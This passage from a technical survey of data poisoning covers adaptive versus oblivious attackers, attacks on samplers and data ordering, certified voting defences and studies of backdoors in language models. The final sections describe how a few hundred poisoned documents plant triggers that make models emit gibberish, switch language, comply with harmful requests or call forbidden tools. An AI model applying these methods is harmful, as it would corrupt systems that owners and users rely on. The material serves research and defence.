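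Blanc and colleagues used the lemma to show that subsampling works whenever any method does. Suppose that some other learner, trained on m examples, is as safe from adaptive attackers as the original learner is from oblivious ones. Its behaviour on random batches of m clean examples, under every permitted alteration, then gives an estimate of how much an oblivious attacker could achieve against the original. If the pool is much larger than m², this estimate is nearly the same whether the batches are drawn from the pool or from the true distribution. An oblivious attack on the pool's distribution therefore gains no more than one on the true distribution, apart from a small error, so the filter is safe.

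They also proved outright that the filter works when the attacker only adds examples, but left other kinds of alteration open.

### The equivalence

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, settled the general case. They assign a cost to each alteration of an example, with infinite cost for those the attack model forbids. An adaptive attacker may make any changes whose average cost per example is at most 1. An oblivious attacker may change the distribution as long as the expected cost of turning a clean draw into an altered one is at most 1. For replacement with budget η, each change has cost 1/η, so at most a fraction η can change.

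Let v be the largest number of values that one example can take under the attack model, counting its original value. If only binary labels can change, v is 2. If the attacker can only remove examples, v is also 2, because each example either stays or goes. If the attacker can replace examples freely, v is the number of possible examples.

The theorem covers any learner that trains on s examples and any ε above 0. If the pool size N is of order

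s⁴ (ln v)²/ε⁴,

then, for every data distribution and every bad event, these two probabilities differ by at most ε:

- the highest probability of the bad event that an oblivious attacker can achieve when the learner trains on s examples directly;
- the highest probability that an adaptive attacker can achieve by altering the pool before the learner trains on s examples drawn from it without replacement.

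The theorem applies only to attackers who make the same kind of alteration. For example, it implies that nasty classification noise is equivalent to agnostic noise, because the attacker changes only labels in both, but it doesn't imply that replacing examples is equivalent to adding them.

### Where the price comes from

An adaptive attacker can correlate draws from the pool in a way that no single oblivious attacker can. Suppose the pool consists of fair bits and the attacker may alter half of them. The attacker can flip every copy of the rarer value, which makes the pool all zeros or all ones, each with probability 1/2, so two draws from it always match. An oblivious attacker produces independent draws from one fixed distribution, and such draws cannot always match if zeros and ones are equally likely.

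An oblivious attacker can produce the same result by tossing a coin to choose between "always 0" and "always 1". The attacker doesn't need the coin, because for any bad event, one of the two choices makes it at least as likely as the coin toss does. Blanc and Valiant proved that after subsampling, any adaptive attack looks like a random choice among oblivious attacks.

The proof works by hypothetically revealing j random examples of the altered pool. In the example above, one revealed bit shows whether the pool is all zeros or all ones, after which the remaining bits are independent. In general, revealing j examples leaves the s drawn examples within s√((ln v)/j) of independence, ignoring constants. To bring this down to ε, j must be of order s²(ln v)/ε².

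Revealing examples also introduces a second error, because the more we reveal, the further the distribution of the rest can be from any that an oblivious attacker could have produced. This error is about s√(j ln v/N). Substituting the value of j and requiring the error to be at most ε gives the pool size in the theorem.

This pool is too large for most uses. With s = 1,000, v = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ examples, before any constant factor. With s = 10, it gives about 48 million. If the attacker can replace whole documents of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln v is about 11,500, which multiplies these figures by more than 200 million. The theorem therefore shows that the required pool size is polynomial in s, but does not give a practical method. Blanc and Valiant still recommend that practitioners try subsampling when they cannot tell which kind of attack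 to expect.

Some increase is unavoidable. Suppose a learner has to estimate how many kinds of message exist, all equally common, by counting pairs of the same kind in a sample. Among 10,000 messages there are about 50 matching pairs if a million kinds exist, and about 100 if half a million do. An oblivious attacker who removes 2 per cent of the distribution can change the expected number of pairs by only about 2 per cent. An adaptive attacker who removes 2 per cent of the sample can delete one message from every matching pair, which leaves the learner with no information about the number of kinds.

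Blanc and Valiant proved that this problem requires on the order of √m examples against an oblivious remover and m against an adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the largest possible number of kinds. The pool must therefore sometimes be of order s², compared with the s⁴ required in their theorem.

### When no pool is large enough

The factor ln v also matters because it can be infinite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) studied learners that estimate the data distribution itself, knowing only that it belongs to a certain class. Ben-David and colleagues had shown in 2023 that every class learnable from clean data stays learnable, up to an error proportional to η, when an oblivious attacker adds examples. Lechner and colleagues found a learnable class for which this guarantee fails against an adaptive attacker,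 however much data the learner has.

The attacker starts with a sample from one distribution and adds the points that an attacker who removes examples would have deleted from a sample of a very different distribution. The learner then cannot reliably tell which of the two it is facing.

Lechner and colleagues explain why this does not contradict the equivalence. The pool has to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible examples, and their class has no limit on that number, so no finite pool is enough. They call the problem somewhat contrived. The equivalence does apply to a learner that reads only a fixed number of bits from each example, because its v is always finite.

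For removal, v is 2 even if there are infinitely many possible examples, so the equivalence predicts no such gap. This agrees with the results on learning distributions, where even an oblivious attacker can make some learnable classes unlearnable by removing examples.

### An attacker who watches the sampler

The filter assumes that the attack ends before sampling begins. If data arrive continuously, the owner may have to sample them as they arrive, and the attacker may see the current sample before sending the next example. A sample can also influence later data without an attacker. For example, an online shop that bases its recommendations on a sample of past purchases influences the purchases it will sample next.

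Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of fixed size s from a stream of unknown length. It stores the first s items. When a later item i arrives, it stores that item with probability s/i, replacing a randomly chosen item in the sample. Every item seen so far is then equally likely to be in the sample. If each of the first i − 1 items was in the sample with probability s/(i − 1), and each stored item stays with probability 1 − 1/i, then each earlier item is still in the sample with probability s/i, the same as the new item.

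Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, describe a simple attack on this method. The attacker first sends the number 0.5. If the sampler stores a number, the attacker sends only higher numbers from then on, and if the sampler rejects it, only lower ones. Each new number is the midpoint of the range that remains. As a result, every number the sampler ever stored is smaller than every number it rejected. With s = 1,000 and a stream of a million numbers, the sampler stores about 7,900 along the way, so the final sample comes entirely from the smallest 0.8 per cent of the stream.

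The usual theory does not predict this failure because it assumes that the stream is fixed in advance. Call a sample representative if, for every cutoff, the share of numbers below it differs by at most ε between the sample and the stream. If the stream is fixed, a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is representative with probability 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension, which is 1 for cutoffs. The proof only has to consider cutoffs that divide the data differently, and a million fixed numbers allow at most a million and one divisions. Under attack, the numbers depend on the sampler's earlier random choices, so nobody can list these divisions before the sampling starts.

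The attack does need extreme precision, since each step halves the range. On a scale with finitely many values, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved that reservoir sampling stays representative if

s ≥ 2(ln M + ln(2/δ))/ε²,

where M is the number of cutoffs or, in general, the number of sets whose shares must match.

The attacker chooses each item before the sampler makes its random choice, so no item can push the sample in a chosen direction on average. At any one cutoff, the gap between the sample and the stream, suitably scaled, is therefore a random walk whose steps average zero, as in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality. The gap exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−ε²s/2), and summing this bound over all M cutoffs gives the formula.

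For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a scale of a million values requires a sample of about 15,300, and 64-bit numbers require about 39,700. Neither figure depends on the length of the stream. For a stream of n items, keeping the sample representative at every moment, not just at the end, adds only terms of order ln(1/ε) and ln ln n inside the brackets, up to a constant factor.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also showed that, for some collections of sets with VC dimension 1, a sample smaller than a constant times ln M/ln n is not safe, so the required sample size does depend on ln M. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, report that later work identified the Littlestone dimension as the quantity that determines the sample size needed. This dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on any learner who predicts labels one at a time, while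 keeping all the labels consistent with some rule in the class. For cutoffs on a scale of M values, it is about log₂ M, because the opponent can keep halving the range.

These guarantees concern how well the sample represents the stream, including the attacker's examples. If 1 per cent of the stream is poisoned, about 1 per cent of a representative sample is too.

### An attacker who knows or controls the draw

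Blanc and Valiant note that, by their theorem, hiding the data from the attacker adds little protection once the learner subsamples. But the learner must keep its choice of examples secret until the attack is over. An attacker who knows which examples were chosen can concentrate all the allowed corruption on them, which makes subsampling worse than training on the whole pool.

An attacker who controls the draw may not need to alter any examples. In 2021, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, demonstrated this on neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, updates a model on one small batch of examples at a time and relies on the batches being random. Suppose the batches have losses L₁, L₂ and so on, and the step size is γ. One pass through the data then takes the parameters from θ to approximately

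θ − γ Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ) + γ² Σⱼ Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ ∇²Lⱼ(θ) ∇Lᵢ(θ).

The first sum is the same in every order. The second depends on which batches came earlier, which gives the attacker something to manipulate.

The attacker left the first pass unchanged while training a small substitute model on the same batches, then sorted the data by the substitute's loss, for example from low to high. On CIFAR-10, changing only the order of the batches lowered a network's test accuracy from 90.5 per cent to between 78 and 80 per cent. Its accuracy on the training images stayed above 99 per cent, so the owner would not have noticed the damage from training accuracy alone. When the attacker also moved images between batches, still using each image once per pass, test accuracy fell to between 26 and 31 per cent. On a collection of news articles, reordering the batches had almost no effect, while moving articles between batches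 lowered accuracy by 2 to 34 percentage points.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors by choosing genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch. The trigger worked 91 per cent of the time on average when the attacker could see the model and 68 per cent when the attacker could not, compared with 99 per cent for ordinary poisoned images. The networks were small by current standards, but the experiments show that counting altered examples can miss an attack entirely, because this attack alters none. The attacker needs access to the software or hardware that delivers the data, such as the storage system or the code that picks the batches. Shumailov and colleagues observed that trainers rarely test whether the data arrives in random order.

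## How can a prediction be certified against a number of altered examples?

A learner can certify a prediction by training many models on small parts of its training set and letting them vote. Each altered example affects only the models trained on it, so if the winning label leads by enough votes, no attack that alters up to a certain number of examples can change the result. Gao et al. and Hanneke et al. used such votes to bound a risk averaged over random training sets and test points, whereas a certificate applies to one prediction from the actual training set, whatever distribution the data came from.

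The owner can compute a certificate from a training set that may already be poisoned. Suppose that altering k or fewer examples in the present set cannot change a prediction, and that an attacker has already altered at most k. The clean set then differs from the present one by at most k alterations, so training on it would have given the same prediction.

### Bagging

In bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 to make predictions steadier, each model trains on s examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n in the training set. The prediction is the label that models trained on these subsamples output most often.

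To find the certificate, suppose an attacker replaces k of the n examples. A single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − k/n, and s draws miss them with probability (1 − k/n)^s. If we make the same draws from the clean and the altered set, the two subsamples are identical unless a draw hits an altered position. The attack can therefore lower the winner's share of the vote by at most 1 − (1 − k/n)^s and raise any other label's share by at most the same amount. The winner stays ahead if its lead exceeds

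2(1 − (1 − k/n)^s).

For n = 10,000, s = 100 and a lead of 0.8, this holds as long as (1 − k/n)^100 is above 0.6, which allows up to 50 replacements. With s = 1,000 and the same lead, the limit falls to five. Smaller subsamples give larger certificates, but they make the models less accurate, which reduces the lead.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive the same number for replacements using a different method. They also prove that no larger number can be certified without assumptions about the training method, because for any larger k, some training method produces the same vote shares but the leading label can lose its lead.

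They also give separate bounds for weaker attackers. When an attacker only removes examples, drawing subsamples from what is left is the same as drawing them from the full set and keeping only those that contain no removed examples. If a is the share of subsamples kept, the clean lead is at most a times the new lead plus 1 − a. The prediction therefore holds whenever the clean lead is above 1 − a, without the factor of two. In the example, the prediction survives 159 removals or 58 additions.

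Training a model on every possible subsample is impractical, so the owner has to estimate the vote shares. Suppose there are two labels and 900 of 1,000 trained models predict the winning one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true share is at least 0.84 with 99.9 per cent confidence. The certificate then covers 41 replacements, compared with 50 if the true share were known to be 0.9. With 10,000 models and the same observed share, it would cover 47.

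Drawing subsamples without replacement makes little difference when the training set is large. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) derive certificates for both methods in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. In the example, a subsample misses 50 altered examples with probability 0.606 with replacement and 0.604 without, so the certificate is 50 either way. The methods differ more with 100 examples and subsamples of 50. Each example is then in half of all subsamples drawn without replacement but in only 39.5 per cent of those drawn with replacement, because some draws repeat. With a lead of 0.8, the prediction is certified against one altered example if subsamples are drawn with replacement, but against none if they are drawn without.

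Chen and colleagues describe their certificate as tighter than that of Jia and colleagues because it drops two rounding terms, but each term is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for n = 10,000 and s = 100. Their suggestion that an owner give every model the examples known to be clean, and subsample only the rest, is more useful.

### Partition voting

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) remove the randomness by splitting the training set into separate parts and training one model on each. They assign each example to a part by hashing its content, as in the voting method from Gao and colleagues that withstands reordering. For images, the hash is the remainder after dividing the sum of the pixel values by the number of parts. Training must also be deterministic, so they sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed for each model.

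Adding or removing one example then affects exactly one model. Replacing an example can affect two, because the old example leaves one part and the new one may go into another. An attacker who knows the hash function can choose which parts new examples go into, but the certificate already allows for the worst choice.

Suppose 150 models vote for the winning label and 60 for the runner-up. Each model whose training data is altered can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead of 90 by two. After 45 additions or removals, the vote can be tied at 105 each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label with the smaller index, so the certificate is 45 if the winner has the smaller index and 44 if the runner-up does. Each replacement can reduce the lead by up to four. After 22 replacements, the winner still leads by at least 106 to 104, so the certificate for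 replacements is 22 whichever label has the smaller index.

With 100 parts of 100 examples and a vote of 90 to 10, partition voting certifies about 20 replacements, compared with 50 for bagging with the same lead. Bagging certifies more because altered examples often fall into the same subsample, whereas the partition bound must be calculated as if each one affects different models. But partition voting needs only 100 models, and its certificates hold with certainty. In their image experiments, Levine and Feizi also obtained larger median certificates than Jia and colleagues.

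The same certificates cover backdoors planted through the training data, provided the owner computes them for the input with the trigger in it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such a certificate helps only if the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

### Hash bagging

Ordinary bagging has a weakness if the owner trains a fixed set of models and the attacker knows which examples each one used. With 100 subsamples of 100 from 10,000 examples, each example is in one subsample on average, but about 180 examples are in four or more by chance. An attacker who alters the most used examples can probably change the training data of half the models with about a dozen alterations.

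In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) replace the random draws with hash functions so that every example is used equally often. One hash function splits the 10,000 examples into 100 parts, as in partition voting, so an attacker needs 51 additions or removals to reach more than half of the models.

Using several hash functions lets the owner choose the number of models and the size of their training sets separately. If each model needs 500 examples, one hash function divides 10,000 examples among 20 models. Five hash functions give 100 models, with each example used in five of them. One added example can affect 5 per cent of the models in both cases, so the worst-case guarantee barely changes, but the larger vote depends less on how any one split happens to group the examples. Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against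 Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), also reuses each example in several models according to a fixed plan, and it improves on the certificates of plain partition voting.

### Certificates for a whole test set

Adding up individual certificates, like measuring adversarial risk, lets the attacker choose a different altered training set for each test input. A single altered set may not be able to change every vulnerable prediction.

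Suppose five models, A to E, classify three messages, and each message gets three correct votes and two wrong ones. The correct votes come from A, B and C on the first message, from C, D and E on the second, and from A, B and D on the third. Changing one correct vote can change the prediction for any of these messages, so each prediction has a certificate of 0. But no model voted correctly on all three messages, so one added example, which affects only one model, can change at most two predictions.

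Chen and colleagues find the general worst case by searching all choices of examples to alter for the one that changes the most predictions. This search is NP-hard, so they split a large test set into blocks, solve each block separately and add up the results. The sum may overstate the number of changed predictions but never understates it. Larger blocks give tighter bounds but take longer to solve, and blocks of one input are equivalent to certifying each prediction separately.

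### When the attacker changes only labels

Certificates can cover many more altered examples if the inputs are trustworthy and only the labels may have been changed. One method is randomised smoothing, which Rosenfeld and colleagues applied to labels in 2020. In its simplest form, the owner flips each training label with a fixed probability, trains a model, repeats this many times and takes the models' majority vote. The random flips partly hide the attacker's changes.

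With two labels and a flip probability of 0.4, altering one label changes the distribution of the noisy labels by a total variation distance of 0.2, altering six by about 0.37, and altering seven by about 0.42. A change below 0.4 cannot overturn a lead of 0.8 in the vote, so a prediction with that lead is certified against at least six altered labels. More noise lets the certificate cover more altered labels but leaves the models less to learn from. Levine and Feizi explain that Rosenfeld and colleagues used only linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the result of the vote without training a large ensemble.

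Levine and Feizi adapted partition voting to defend against altered labels. Every model learns features from all the images without their labels, then is trained on the labels in its own part only, so an altered label can affect only one model's vote. On CIFAR-10, this method certified half of the test images against 392 altered labels, compared with 175 for smoothing.

These certificates still rest on the assumption that one altered label is enough to change a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) compute how many labels an attacker would have to alter to change each model's vote. Suppose that four of five models vote for the winner and that changing their votes takes 7, 12, 15 and 20 altered labels. The attacker has to change two votes,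 which takes at least 7 + 12 = 19 altered labels, so the prediction is certified against 18. Counting models alone would certify it against only 1.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that, with more than two classes, the smallest successful attack can be found in polynomial time. It is enough to calculate, for each other class, the fewest training labels an attacker must alter for that class to overtake the original winner, rather than search every combination of votes. On CIFAR-10, ten models with this information certified up to 26.5 per cent more altered labels in the median than 1,000 models without it. The main experiments used infinitely wide networks, whose training is equivalent to a simpler kernel method that allows exact calculation. For ordinary networks, the calculation has to rely on looser bounds on how far training can move the parameters.

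### Certified accuracy and its cost

Because a stable prediction can be wrong, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the prediction is both correct and certified for a given budget. The table shows the budget at which Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy falls to 50 per cent. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The times are for training all the models one after another on a single graphics processor, and they exclude the feature learning used in the last two rows.

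| Data | Attacker may | Models | Accuracy, no attack | Certified budget | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels | 50 | 90.9% | 25 | 0.8 hours |
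| CIFAR-10 | Change labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |

These figures date from 2020, when Jia and colleagues also published their bagging certificate. The result for digits is strong, at nearly 1 per cent of the training set. On CIFAR-10, nine additions or removals amount to four replacements among 50,000 images, and certifying against them lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points compared with an ordinary network. The main drawback is that each model trains on few examples, while the added training time is minor at this scale. With 250 parts, a CIFAR-10 model trains on about 200 images and is right only 35 per cent of the time, so the vote is too close to certify much.

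Jia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 91.1 per cent on MNIST with 100 altered training images, using 1,000 models trained on 100 images each. They also reported that earlier certificates based on differential privacy or smoothing guaranteed nothing against that many alterations, even on the easier task of telling ones from sevens.

Splitting the data works worst for rare inputs. If only 40 training messages are of some unusual kind and the owner trains 1,000 models on separate parts of the data, at least 960 of the models are trained without any such message. The vote on a new message of that kind may be stable because most models had no relevant examples to learn from.

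Partitioning the training data also reduces accuracy more when examples depend on one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph partly by their links. With 100 plain partitions, accuracy without any attack falls to just over 20 per cent. If the owner splits the links into more than about 30 parts, the vote is less accurate than a network that ignores links. The paper's method brings accuracy back to between 70 and 80 per cent in most cases, but on smaller data sets it yields hardly any usable certificate against even one poisoned label or link.

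### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that the number of clean examples a task requires limits how much poison any defence can tolerate. Let s be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the right label for a given test input with, say, 90 per cent probability. According to the conjecture, no learner trained on n examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of n/s alterations. With more alterations than that, an attacker who knows the data distribution can make the learner do no better than guessing.

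Intuitively, if n/s of the n training examples are altered, a random sample of s examples contains one altered example on average, so a learner may be unable to reliably select s unaltered examples.

Wang and colleagues support this with two facts about any pair of data distributions that give the test input different correct labels. If Δ is the total variation distance between the distributions, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/Δ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by altering a fraction Δ of the examples on average. So the closer the distributions are, the more data the learner needs and the fewer examples the attacker has to alter.

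They present proofs for three simplified tasks. In the easiest, inputs fall into known groups, and the learner only has to learn which label belongs to which group. With 50 equally common groups, 114 clean examples include the test input's group with 90 per cent probability. In a training set of 10,000, n/s is then about 88. An attacker can swap the labels of the test group and one other by relabelling about 400 examples, and the result looks just like clean data in which those two groups have each other's labels. Partition voting with 88 models certifies nearly 40 additions or removals, so the true limit lies within a moderate factor of 88. In the second task, the learner must memorise many unrelated inputs one by one, and in the third, each class forms a bell-shaped cloud.

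The proofs show only that a learner needs at least a certain number of clean examples. The conjecture also requires this number to be enough, up to a constant. It is enough in the first two tasks, where seeing the right group or input once determines the label, but it can be far too small when the data are noisy.

In the coin problem, suppose the coin comes up heads 51 per cent of the time and the learner must treat heads and tails alike. The learner needs about 4,100 clean tosses to predict heads with 90 per cent probability, so n/s is about 244 for a million tosses. But if an attacker alters 9,000 of the million tosses, the majority is still heads on about 98 per cent of training sets. The gap between n/s and the number of alterations a simple majority tolerates widens as the coin gets closer to fair, so no single constant makes the conjecture true for every coin. Partition voting with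 244 models would certify fewer than 100 additions or removals here, far below what a simple majority tolerates.

The conjecture is therefore more plausible for tasks with clean labels and well-separated classes. Where it holds, partition voting is the best possible defence up to a constant factor, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible. Wang and colleagues tested the benefit of needing fewer examples by adding stronger data augmentation, which trains a model on randomly modified copies of its images. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so the owner could train twice as many, and the certified budgets roughly doubled. On a collection of German traffic signs, the budgets more than tripled.

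The limit also applies to one known test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that averaging the limit over all test inputs treats each input as if it had its own set of poisoned examples, so the average does not describe an attack on overall accuracy.

### Voting among language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a certificate for the tenth token is of no use if the attacker can change the third. The model's owner may also accept changes in wording as long as the model does not produce certain harmful text.

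Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore certify two properties. An output is stable if no token can change, and valid if the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models vote on the next token, with 50 votes for "wait", 40 for "stop" and 10 for "pay". Five altered examples could tie "wait" and "stop", so the token is certain to stay the same only against four or fewer. To make "pay" win, the attacker has to take votes from both of the others until each has 33. This requires 24 altered examples, so the output is safe from "pay" against up to 23.

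In experiments, Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's tool calls against harmful changes when an attacker modifies up to 0.5 per cent of the data. For models trained on human preferences, they certified that the first eight tokens would not change. Voting also reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. Measured by these certificates, fine-tuning on example answers was considerably more secure than training on preferences.

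Partition voting adds little computation to training, since each example still goes to only one model. But every model has to run for every token, so 100 models take 100 times the computation of one. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the delay by fine-tuning only part of each model, which weakened the guarantees.

Predictions are harder to certify for the largest language models. A model trained from scratch on a hundredth of the data would be much weaker, and training hundreds of full-strength models is infeasible. Owners can instead start every voting model from the same pretrained model and split only the fine-tuning data among them. The certificate then covers only alterations to the fine-tuning data, because a poisoned document in the shared pretraining data can affect every vote.

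## How many altered documents change a large language model?

Adding about 250 documents to the training data was enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported this in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. More complex behaviours have needed far more documents, and in another study, models did not learn one such behaviour at all.

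These attacks take place in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of mostly public text. In earlier studies, the attacker controlled a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Larger training sets make the attack harder if the attacker needs a fixed share of the text, but easier if a fixed number of documents is enough, because larger sets draw on more sources to which outsiders can add text.

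### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues work at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. They pretrained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal, which makes good use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into each set at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

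The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise. Each altered document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. According to Anthropic's account of the study, this behaviour is easy to measure right after pretraining, whereas many of the more harmful behaviours show up reliably only after further training.

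To measure whether the attack succeeded, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is then noticeably degraded.

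The table gives the results for 250 documents and the standard amount of text. The increases at the end of training are approximate values from Anthropic's charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Altered share of tokens | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
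| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The altered share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the first row to the last, but the attack does not get weaker. With 500 altered documents, all four model sizes showed increases between about 355 and 460. For the two smaller sizes, halving or doubling the clean text also had little effect on how many altered documents a model had to train on before the backdoor appeared.

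No run with 100 altered documents succeeded. In the runs with 500, perplexity began to climb after 20 to 25 per cent of training, when the models had been trained on 100 to 125 altered documents. The threshold therefore seems to lie somewhat above 100, but Souly and colleagues tested no number between 100 and 250. The altered documents had the same average length in every run, about 1,680 tokens, so the study does not show whether success depends on the number of altered documents or the number of altered tokens.

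### Is it the number or the share?

To test a wider range of shares of altered examples with less computation, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They trained for 300 steps with between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples altered. After a given number of altered examples, the attack's success rate was about the same whatever the share, although runs with a lower share had trained on much more clean text by then.

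Models needed somewhat more altered examples when many fell into the same training batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on altered data. When an attacker's documents are scattered through a large collection, nearly every one produces its own update.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many altered examples the attack required. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 altered examples for all three training set sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000.

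For the Llama runs, they fitted a formula for the success rate with k altered examples among n:

0.86 · n^(−0.86^k).

To keep the success rate constant as n grows, 0.86^k · ln n must stay the same, so k grows only with the logarithm of ln n. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 requires between three and four more altered ones. Souly and colleagues note that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact form deserves little trust. The formula also caps success at 86 per cent, but a model they trained on 100 altered examples out of 1,000 complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests containing the trigger.

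*SilentCall* (2026) also compared the effects of the number of altered examples and their share of the training data, using a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool it should not. The paper reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, with 25 to 3,181 altered examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. Whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of altered examples and showed no steady trend with their share. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. The amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, so these runs are a weaker test of dilution than the runs with Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

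Even where the share of altered examples does not matter, the number needed for a given model varies with the learning rate and the order of the data. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number of altered examples needed for 80 per cent success fell from 90 to 20. Altered examples placed at the very start of fine-tuning were mostly ineffective, because the clean training that followed removed the backdoor.

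### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, which contained no German. A copy trained this way can pick up a trait from data that show no sign of it, but this one never answered in German.

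After training with an additional 100,000 lists, written for other users and without the German instruction, the model responded in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. Longer training on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect. Training on twenty times as many altered lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4 per cent of answers.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate was zero when all the lists were clean, 59 per cent when 30 per cent were altered, and zero when all were altered. Clean examples can also strengthen the attack when there is no teacher model. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 digits that carried a white patch and the false label 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits of the same classes without the patch, the share of other digits that the patch made the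 classifier call a 7 rose from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

They explain this with ridge regression, which fits a linear rule while penalising large weights. In the altered data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data do not determine which of them goes with the planted behaviour. Suppose the task is a feature of size 3 with weight a, the trigger is a feature of size 1 with weight b, and an altered example should get a score of 1. Then 3a + b = 1, and the penalty a² + b² is smallest at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. A prompt with the trigger but a different task scores only 0.1.

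Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, should score 0, which forces a to 0 and b up to 1. The same prompt now scores 1, so the trigger works everywhere.

This result is consistent with the 250-document study because the two studies add different kinds of clean data. Most pretraining text has nothing to do with the trigger or the planted behaviour. The clean lists resemble the altered ones in everything except the trigger, and this contrast shows the model what to associate with the behaviour. In the Llama runs, Souly and colleagues always matched the altered examples with an equal number of harmful requests that had no trigger and were refused, so the contrast was present however much other data they added. Clarke and colleagues also found that a minimum number of altered examples is necessary, however many clean ones there are.

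Testing suspicious data on its own can therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the owner mixes the data with the rest of the training set.

### What survives later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives the training that follows. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were altered. They then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on example answers and applying DPO, the preference training described earlier. They tested four planted behaviours, each in separate models.

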